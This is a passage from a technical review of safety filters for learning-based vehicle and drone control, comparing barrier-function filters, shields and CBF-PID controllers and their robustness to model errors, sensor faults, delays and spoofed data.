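| Learned policy with CBF-PID | 7 | 5 | 65 | 58 |
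| Rule-based planner with MPC | 8 | not tested | 113 | not tested |
| Safe-RMM without its robust training | 0 | 0 | 156 | 165 |
| Safe-RMM | 0 | 0 | 162 | 165 |

The CBF-PID controller had 12 collisions in 400 episodes, 96% fewer than the 285 for the PID controller without a shield. Safe-RMM had none, and its efficiency score was more than twice that of the CBF-PID controller in both scenarios.

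The observation errors do not explain the CBF-PID controller's collisions. Its collision rate was 3% both with perfect observations (3 in 100 episodes) and with errors (9 in 300). The rule-based planner's rate was also the same with and without errors, at 4%.

The unshielded controller's 285 collisions may overstate how badly a policy trained without a shield would drive. The controller is not among the three systems that Zhang and colleagues list as trained, so it may be a policy that trained with a shield and came to depend on it.

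### How much a clean record proves

A system can have no collisions in a test and still be dangerous. If its true collision rate is p per episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a rate as incompatible with the result if this probability is below 5%. The highest compatible rate is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

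or roughly 3/n. With 50 episodes, this is 5.8%, so each single zero in the original results, which list every scenario and condition separately, is compatible with a collision in every seventeenth episode. With all 400 episodes, it falls to 0.75%.

| Result | Observed collision rate | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RMM, one scenario and condition: 0 in 50 | 0% | up to 5.8% |
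| Safe-RMM, all episodes: 0 in 400 | 0% | up to 0.75% |
| CBF-PID: 12 in 400 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Rule-based planner with MPC: 8 in 200 | 4.0% | 1.7% to 7.7% |
| PID without a shield: 285 in 400 | 71% | 67% to 76% |

The ranges for CBF-PID and the rule-based planner overlap almost entirely, so the test does not show which is safer. The difference between CBF-PID and Safe-RMM is clear only in the pooled results. If the two were equally safe, the chance that CBF-PID would have all 12 collisions would be less than 1 in 4,000. In the intersection test with perfect observations, CBF-PID had all three collisions, and the corresponding chance is about 1 in 8.

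The calculation assumes independent episodes, but these were probably not fully independent, because they are variations on two situations and the paper mentions only one trained policy per system and scenario. If a policy fails only in other situations, more episodes of these two will not reveal it. The limit of 0.75% therefore applies to these two situations, not to driving in general.

The same method gives an upper limit on the collision rate in the tests at the two junctions in Aachen. The 60 runs with each filter added up to 14 vehicle-hours of driving. The vehicles covered less than the 700 km they would have driven at the speed limit, and even 700 km without a collision is compatible with a rate of about one every 230 km. This matters most for the backup CBF, which lost its guarantee in almost a quarter of its runs, so its test record is the only evidence that it is safe.

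Testing alone becomes impractical when crash rates are very low. To show that a system crashes in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, a researcher needs about 30,000 independent episodes without a crash. A proof avoids this problem, but it covers only what its model includes.

### What made the difference

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the PID controller's limited capability held back the learned policy. Their experiment does not establish this, because Safe-RMM and the CBF-PID controller differ in several ways.

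The paper says the learning algorithm is the same in both systems, but it also gives the 2022 shield as the source of the CBF-PID system, which Zhang and colleagues trained with a different algorithm. The robust part of the training does not seem to matter for safety, since Safe-RMM had no collisions without it either.

The 2022 shield's barrier function uses a following distance that accounts for braking. Safe-RMM's barrier function surrounds the car with an ellipse whose length and width grow in proportion to the car's speed. The ellipse is a type of headway rule, so there may be states in which no permitted control satisfies it.

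Safe-RMM enforces the barrier conditions on the control that the car executes. The 2022 shield checks only whether some safe control exists and then, as far as its description shows, executes the PID command. This could explain the 12 collisions even if the PID controller was not at fault.

A fairer test would use the same policy and barrier function throughout and change only the controller. It would also include a PID controller whose command the barrier function corrects, as in Hegde and Bouroche's Hybrid Safety Shield. That shield had no crashes in its own tests, but those tests were easier.

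The rule-based planner's results also cast doubt on how much of Safe-RMM's safety comes from its controller. The planner used a robust model predictive controller too, but had 8 collisions in 200 episodes. If the two controllers were the same, the barrier conditions did not guarantee safety on their own. Unlike the planner, Safe-RMM's policy was penalized in training whenever the controller found no solution, so it probably learned to avoid situations that the controller could not handle. The combination worked well in the test, but its safety depended partly on a neural network, which a safety filter is supposed to avoid.

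In all three driving comparisons, the winning method came from the researchers who ran the test, or from a group that included one of them, which is another reason for caution. They knew their own method best and chose the situations, measures and competing methods. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning every filter and publishing their code. All of these tests also took place in simulation.

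### What safety costs in speed and comfort

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the collision-free filters raised the number of vehicles that reached their goals from 0.87 to about 1.2 per second, because no vehicles were lost to crashes. The backup-horizon filter was equally safe at all four values of λ tested, from 0.1 to 1, but at 0.1, the most cautious, only 1.02 vehicles per second reached their goals.

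The CBF-PID controller seems to lose more efficiency. Its efficiency score was 55% lower than the unshielded PID controller's at the intersection and 22% lower on the motorway, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more conservative behaviour. In the 2022 tests of the original shield, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the shield raised the average reward for speed from 445 to 587 at the intersection and from 185 to 927 on the motorway.

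The two papers measure efficiency differently, which may explain the contradiction. The 2022 score adds up the rewards of all steps equally, so a car that crashes early loses much of its score. The later score discounts future rewards, which makes reckless driving look more efficient than it is, because a car that drives fast and then crashes has already collected much of the reward it could get.

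The shield also accounts for only a small part of the CBF-PID controller's low score on the motorway. The PID system scored 74 there without the shield and 58 with it, while Safe-RMM scored 165. Most of the gap between CBF-PID and Safe-RMM must come from the controller, the policy or the crashes of the unshielded system.

Xu and colleagues also compared their controllers with human drivers. They used drone recordings of 1,264 cars and vans that drove a total of 115 km through the roundabout in Aachen. In simulation, they replaced every human driver with one of their fine-tuned policies and the backup-horizon filter. Each vehicle entered at its recorded time, place and speed and followed its recorded route.

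| Measure | Human drivers | Policies with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Arrival time of the next vehicle at which half of drivers enter first | 3.89 s | 1.39 s |
| Typical jerk (median) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No vehicle collided or touched the edge of its lane, and the filter's guarantee held at every step. The policies saved about 90% of the time before they entered the ring. Human drivers usually wait for a gap of almost four seconds before the next vehicle in the ring, but the policies often entered when the gap was less than two seconds.

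They could do so partly because every vehicle knew the speeds and routes of the others. The filter also does not account for right of way and permits any entry it can prove safe. In one case, a vehicle in the ring had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another one in, whereas the human driver had waited 5.4 seconds before entering. This saves time overall, but it would break traffic law and annoy the driver in the ring.

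The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk as under human drivers. Neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk, so a smoother ride may be possible without giving up the guarantee. The barrier filter's corrections are gentler than the shield's emergency braking, but they did not make these vehicles comfortable.

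## When the model, the sensors or the messages are wrong

Most of the guarantees described so far depend on a correct model and accurate, timely information. On real roads, brakes wear out, sensors measure distances inaccurately, and messages arrive late or not at all.

### What each guarantee assumes

The table lists the main assumptions and what each mechanism does when one of them is false.

| Assumption | Safety shield | Barrier-function filter | CBF-PID controller |
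|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle model is correct | Allows actions that lead to states with no way out | Underestimates how fast h falls | As the filter |
| The measured state is correct | Looks up the wrong state | Computes the wrong margin | Computes the wrong margin and the wrong PID error |
| Information is up to date | Checks a state that the vehicle has already left | Corrects the action too late | As the filter, and the PID loop may also oscillate |
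| Others behave as the model allows | Blocks too few actions | Keeps too short a distance | Approves lane changes into gaps that then close |
| Messages arrive and are true | Misses vehicles, or avoids ones that do not exist | As the shield | As the shield |

The last row applies only to connected vehicles, but most of the CBF-PID designs are for such vehicles. Zhang and colleagues add that the earlier safety checks with CBF-PID controllers assume accurate state information.

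### The car with a wrong reading and weak brakes

Suppose the car is again 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, but its sensor always overstates the gap by 5 m. The barrier-function filter with γ = 1 calculates a margin of 9.67 m instead of 4.67 m, so it brakes at 3.1 m/s² instead of 4.6 m/s². It then slows the car smoothly towards a stop at a measured gap of 2 m, which is actually 3 m past the front of the obstacle, so the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

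If the sensor is correct but the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a crash is already unavoidable at 40 m. At 60 m the car could still stop in time, but the filter doesn't make it do so. The table shows the speed at impact if the agent keeps proposing to accelerate.

| Starting gap | Fault | Barrier-function filter | Model predictive shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
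| 40 m | Reading 5 m too long | 5.5 m/s | 5.5 m/s |
| 40 m | Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 60 m | Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | about 6 m/s | 11.2 m/s |

A CBF-PID controller that corrects the PID command gives the same results as the filter because both cap the acceleration at the same value. With weak brakes, the shield does worse because it lets the agent accelerate for longer before braking.

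The wrong reading produces no warning. The quadratic program has a solution at every step until the impact, and the filter never needs to brake at the limit. The shield applies its backup for many steps in a row, but it would also do this with a correct reading. Comparing predicted and measured motion shows nothing unusual either, because a constant offset does not change how fast the gap shrinks. Only a second source of information, such as another sensor, can reveal the error.

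Weak brakes produce detectable signs, but these appear late. In the run from 60 m, the car follows every command until the filter requires braking of more than 4 m/s², after about 1.5 seconds. By then the car is 32 m from the obstacle and needs 36 m to stop. About a second later, h becomes negative and the program has no solution. With the shield, an engineer could detect the fault from one step of full braking, because the predicted final clearance falls by about 0.7 m when it should stay constant. This is also too late for the car, so the test is useful only if it is done before the car needs to brake.

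A low γ can protect against such an error. With the weak brakes, the car can stop in time only if d − 2 is at least v²/8. At the edge of this region, h is v²/24 and the barrier condition allows an acceleration of at most −6 + γv/4. As long as v ≤ 8/γ, this requires braking at 4 m/s² or more, and 4 m/s² is the most the brakes can deliver. At speeds up to 20 m/s, a filter with γ = 0.4 would therefore keep the car safe, even though its designer assumed the wrong braking limit. But it would start limiting the agent 110 m from the obstacle, compared with 65 m for γ = 1.

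### Robust barrier functions

A *robust CBF* builds in such protection deliberately. The filter knows only a measured state x̂, and the designer assumes that the measurement error w is never larger than some bound ε. The filter then requires the barrier condition for every state that the measurement allows:

min over all ‖w‖ ≤ ε of [∇h·f(x̂ − w) + ∇h·g(x̂ − w)u + α(h(x̂ − w))] ≥ 0.

If the true state is among those covered, the true system meets the ordinary condition and stays in the safe set. Safe-RMM uses this inequality but assumes each vehicle knows its own state exactly.

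For the car with a gap error of up to 5 m, the worst case is simply a gap 5 m shorter than the measured one. The condition becomes

ḣ + γ(h − 5) ≥ 0,

where h is the margin calculated from the measured gap. With a reading of 45 m and a true gap of 40 m, the filter again brakes at 4.6 m/s², as it should. But the filter must make the same deduction when the reading is correct. A car with a perfect sensor then stops 7 m from the obstacle instead of 2 m, and if the sensor reads 5 m too short, it stops 12 m away.

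The deduction can also make the program unsolvable. When the sensors correctly read a gap of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter has to allow for a true gap of 35 m, from which the car would stop only 1.7 m from the obstacle. No control satisfies the condition, although the car is safe. The car should still brake fully, so a robust filter needs a fallback for this case.

When braking strength is uncertain, the designer has to assume the weakest braking that could occur. If that is 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must stay at least 52 m from the obstacle instead of 35.3 m. Allowing for both errors raises this to 57 m. A robust filter therefore becomes less useful as its error bounds get looser, and it gives no guarantee once an error exceeds them.

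Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, calculate how much to subtract from the safety margin to allow for errors in position and speed when a vehicle must stay φ seconds behind the one ahead. If every position and speed may be wrong by up to ε, the deduction is ε(2 + φ), which is ε for each vehicle's position plus φε for the follower's speed. With their headway of 1.8 seconds and errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, the deduction is 1.9 m.

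For more complicated vehicles, the worst case has no such formula. In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2024) estimate it while the vehicle is moving and treat model errors as disturbances. The result approximates a robust barrier and is a valid CBF only under conditions that they state. They tested the method on a real quadcopter.

### Robust shielding

A probabilistic shield has a similar problem with its transition probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian stepped into the road in 2 of 100 recorded situations. The estimated risk is 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7%, so a shield that has to keep the risk below 5% can't rely on that estimate. With 20 cases in 1,000 situations, the interval narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the action becomes acceptable.

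*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses probability intervals to build the shield. For every state and action, a program samples the outcomes in a simulator and calculates an interval for the probability of each outcome. It then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals.

The shield gives the agent a *violation budget*, which is the maximum allowed probability that it will break the rule from then on. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst-case transition probabilities, is no larger than the current one. Each state's budget must be at least a calculated upper bound on the risk that remains there under safe behaviour, since otherwise the agent could get stuck without a permitted action.

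This arrangement also deals with the coin-toss example from Heck and colleagues, in which a shield could not determine which of two harmless-looking choices belonged to a safe policy. The agent must declare in advance how it will allocate its budget between heads and tails. If it allocates the whole 50% to heads, its budget is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so the shield can allow disaster after heads and forbid it after tails.

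The paper proves that every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit, whichever probabilities in the intervals are true. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence, both during and after training. A further theorem bounds how much reward the agent can lose because of the shield, compared with the best safe policy. The bound tightens as the intervals narrow, but it requires that the simplified states the shield uses determine what has actually happened.

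Experiments with a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, each in two versions, compared this robust shield with one that used the point estimates. The number of samples for each state-action pair ranged from 10 to 20,000. With few or moderately many samples, the point-estimate shield frequently broke the safety limit, often while earning high rewards. The robust shield kept within the limit but earned less at first. With enough samples, its rewards came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities. In one version of Pacman, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

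Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and even 15 without a violation are compatible with a true risk of 18%. The proofs are therefore much stronger evidence than the measurements. Even thousands of samples can miss a rare outcome, so the designer has to know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each. Because the method tries every action in every state, the samples normally come from a simulator, and the intervals do not cover the simulator's own errors.

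### Old observations

At 20 m/s, a car travels 5 m in a quarter of a second, so ignoring a sensor delay of that length has the same effect as the sensor error above. For a stationary obstacle, the car can easily correct the reading by subtracting the distance it has travelled since the measurement. That correction may not be enough for a moving road user, who may have done something unexpected in the meantime.

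In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build uncertainty about the current state into the safety game. The shield uses the last observed state and the actions the agent has taken since, and allows a new action only if the agent can still win from every state that could have resulted. Solving this game directly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the delay. Their program instead solves the game for no delay, then for one step, then for two, and so on, each time discarding the states from which the agent can't win.

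The shield also has to choose replacement actions without access to the current state. For each possible state, it counts the steps to the nearest unsafe state, then picks the action with the highest average count. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, calls this count the state's *robustness*.

Tests of the shields in the CARLA driving simulator used a deliberately reckless driving program. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield controlled only one of them. The model had more than a million combinations of positions and speeds. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of half a second and 167 seconds for a delay of 1.5 seconds. In the other scenario, pedestrians near a crossing could move 1 m in any direction every half second.

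The shields prevented collisions in all the situations tested. With longer delays they braked earlier, and they switched on and off several times as the behaviour they guarded against did not occur. In the pedestrian scenario, the car occasionally reached a state in which the shield permitted no action, because the model divided distances and speeds into coarse steps. No violation followed, but the safety guarantee did not hold at those moments.

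This method needs an upper limit on the delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses delays missing from the model, but only for linear systems.

### Between two control steps

Even with perfect information, a filter that checks safety ten times a second can miss violations between checks. Suppose two drones cross at right angles, each flying at 20 m/s, and must stay at least 2 m apart. In a tenth of a second they move 2.83 m relative to each other, so they can be exactly 2 m apart at two successive checks but only 1.41 m apart midway through the interval. To guarantee 2 m throughout, the filter would have to require 2.45 m at each check.

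*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) points out this weakness of discrete-time CBFs and uses a variant that covers the whole interval. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses the barrier's first and second derivatives to estimate how it changes during the interval. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) tightens the condition at each check by a state-dependent margin, so the barrier stays non-negative until the next check, provided the quadratic program has a solution. The length of the interval also sets an upper limit on γ, which the earlier example with γ = 20 exceeded.

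Ahmad and colleagues' controller calculates a command that is safe for every state within a box around the current one. It recalculates the command when the vehicle, or another relevant vehicle, is about to leave its box, rather than at fixed intervals. Because the old and new measurements may each be wrong by up to ε, the controller has to recalculate when the measured state comes within 2ε of the box's edge. With a box that extends 5 m in each direction and errors of up to 0.5 m, a car at 20 m/s needs a new command every 0.2 seconds. A larger box requires less computation and fewer messages but makes each command more cautious.

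### Wind and real flights

Most tests on real machines use small multicopters, for which wind is the typical disturbance. Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, add a term to the filtered control that always pushes the vehicle in the direction in which its barrier function b increases. If G is the gradient of b with respect to the control and μ the disturbance, the push contributes ‖G‖² to the rate of change of b, while the disturbance can take away at most ‖G‖‖μ‖. The worst possible balance is −‖μ‖²/4, so

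ḃ ≥ −α(b) − ‖μ‖²/4.

The vehicle may leave the original safe set, but it stays within a slightly larger one whose size depends on the strongest disturbance. The designer has to add the difference to the safety distance. The filter does not need to measure the wind, but it applies its push even when there is no wind.

In simulation, a multicopter had to fly a figure of eight past three small spheres under random disturbances. Agents with the filter had no collisions in 20 tests, but only after Qi and colleagues excluded outliers, which are the most important cases for a safety claim. An agent that had learned to avoid collisions through penalties averaged seven collisions. The researchers then flew a 28-gram quadcopter past obstacles with a fan blowing at it, and it completed the course without a collision.

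A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's position in these flights, so they tested its response to wind but not to sensor errors. The three flights in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) didn't test sensor errors either, because cameras in the room measured the state of a larger quadcopter 240 times a second as it steered around nine cylinders.

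In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), an operator tried to steer a quadcopter into trees and the ground in a forest with a slight wind. The filter combined all the distance constraints into a single barrier function. Disturbances often pushed one of the barrier values below zero, but the vehicle never violated the original distance constraints. The barrier's zero line lay some way inside the true limit, so the negative values gave a warning before any harm occurred.

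In *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025) also work without external cameras. They build the barrier directly from the readings of an onboard range sensor, so errors in the vehicle's map or estimated position cannot affect the filter. The filter corrects the acceleration command from the autopilot's position and velocity loops, much as a CBF-PID controller corrects a PID command. They tested it on a small multirotor in unknown surroundings.

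These flights show that barrier filters can run on real hardware and cope with moderate disturbances. There were too few flights to establish a failure rate, and most used a conventional controller or a human operator instead of a learning agent. Kushwaha and Biron still regard systems with many state variables or incomplete observations as the main obstacle to wider use.

### Drivers who do not cooperate

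The backup-horizon filter of Xu and colleagues assumes that every vehicle runs the same filter. A human driver does not, so the filter needs another assumption about what that driver might do. Deng, Gao and Feroskhan (2024), in *Ensuring Safety in Target Pursuit Control*, assume only an upper limit on the speed and acceleration of all other agents. Their filter subtracts the largest effect that these could have on the barrier. They tested it in simulations of agents pursuing targets that tried to escape.

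The limits have to be generous. If both cars can brake at 6 m/s² and react at once, a car at 20 m/s can follow another at the same speed with a gap of 2 m. But if the car ahead can brake at 9 m/s², it stops in 22.2 m while the follower needs 33.3 m, so the gap has to be 13.1 m to keep the same 2 m margin. In dense traffic, other drivers would probably move into that gap.

When an agent has several neighbours, assumptions about any single one cannot resolve the conflicts between them. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes states in which an agent could avoid either of two others but not both. Engineers call such a state a *leaky corner* because it passes every pairwise safety check. The lane change into a short space involved a similar conflict, since one vehicle required braking and the other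 acceleration.

Choi and colleagues train the policy to avoid situations where such conflicts are likely, instead of checking all combinations of neighbours in advance. Their filter then deals with the most urgent neighbour first. This reduced conflicts with little loss of efficiency in flights with small drones and in simulated air-taxi traffic. The guarantee still covers only pairs of vehicles, so with three or more, safety depends partly on what the policy has learned.

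### False sensor readings

Someone trying to cause a crash can choose the errors that do the most damage, so a defence cannot rely on errors being random or rare. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker controls at most a certain number of sensors and can make them report anything.

Suppose a car's two gap sensors read 40 m and 45 m, and one may be wrong. The car cannot tell which, but it can choose an action that is safe for both gaps. If three sensors read 40, 40 and 45 m and at most one is wrong, the car can reject the 45 because the two correct sensors must agree. It can also check recent readings, since those from a correct sensor have to match how the car has moved.

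The filter of Tan and colleagues generalises this. For every set of sensors that could be the uncorrupted ones, it checks whether their recent readings are consistent, allowing for ordinary noise. Each consistent set gives a region of plausible states, and the quadratic program must satisfy a robust barrier condition for all these regions. The safety theorem assumes that the program always has a solution, which is difficult to verify. If it has none, their drone receives a command to stop.

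The secure filter was tested on a real quadcopter that had to stay within a square 6 m wide. In separate flights, one position reading was replaced with a constant, had noise added to it, was scaled down or was shifted by 1.5 m. With an ordinary barrier filter, the drone left the square in every flight except the one with added noise. With the secure filter, it returned to the square and stayed inside, although after the shift it kept further from one edge than necessary.

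The test was easier for the filter than a real attack would be. The drone carried two sets of sensors, but both inputs to the filter came from the same set, and the researchers altered one copy in software. Two separate sensors would disagree even without an attack, which would make a small false shift harder to detect and the filter more cautious. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to nonlinear systems, which the original method handles only through a simplified linear model.

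### False messages

Connected vehicles can also receive false messages. Ahmad and colleagues consider an intersection without traffic lights, where a roadside computer tells each vehicle which others to give way to. An attacker may slightly falsify the reported positions and speeds, or register vehicles that do not exist. Real vehicles then leave room for the fake ones, which can hold up traffic on several roads.

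Small falsifications are no different from noise, so the robust barrier condition covers them as long as they stay below ε. Larger ones should trigger the vehicles' own checks for implausible data. To deal with imaginary vehicles, the roadside computer gives each vehicle a *trust* score,

τ = R / (R + P + c),

where R is the evidence of good behaviour, P the evidence of bad behaviour, and c a positive constant. Older evidence gradually loses weight. Every vehicle starts with a score of zero. A passed check adds 0.6 to R, but a movement that is physically impossible adds 1,000 to P, so one such report can outweigh a long record of good behaviour.

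The score affects the filter in two ways. A vehicle normally keeps its distance only from the one directly ahead. That vehicle could be imaginary and hide a real one further on, so if its score is below 0.9, the follower also keeps its distance from the next one, and so on until it reaches one it can trust. The score also multiplies γ in the barrier condition, so a follower may reduce its margin to a trusted vehicle at the normal rate but may not reduce its margin to a vehicle with a score of zero.

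In simulations with 30 vehicles, the trust scores shortened the average journey by 17% to 20% compared with an ordinary barrier filter whose γ was fixed at 0.1. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the scores. A score never exceeds 1, so it can only reduce γ, and the faster journeys suggest that the trust-based filter started from a larger γ. The safety result is clearer, since an earlier design without the robust condition had a collision in a simulated attack that combined false vehicles with falsified data, and the new design did not.

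The system must also avoid harming a real vehicle that it has wrongly classified as fake. It lets other vehicles move ahead of a suspected fake only if their own cameras detect nothing there. Ahmad and colleagues simulated such mistakes in 100 runs of each scenario. When the cameras recognised 85% to 95% of objects correctly, between 95% and 99.96% of runs had no collision. The proof that real vehicles remain safe assumes that the cameras never miss one, and the scheme assumes that nobody has tampered with the roadside computer.
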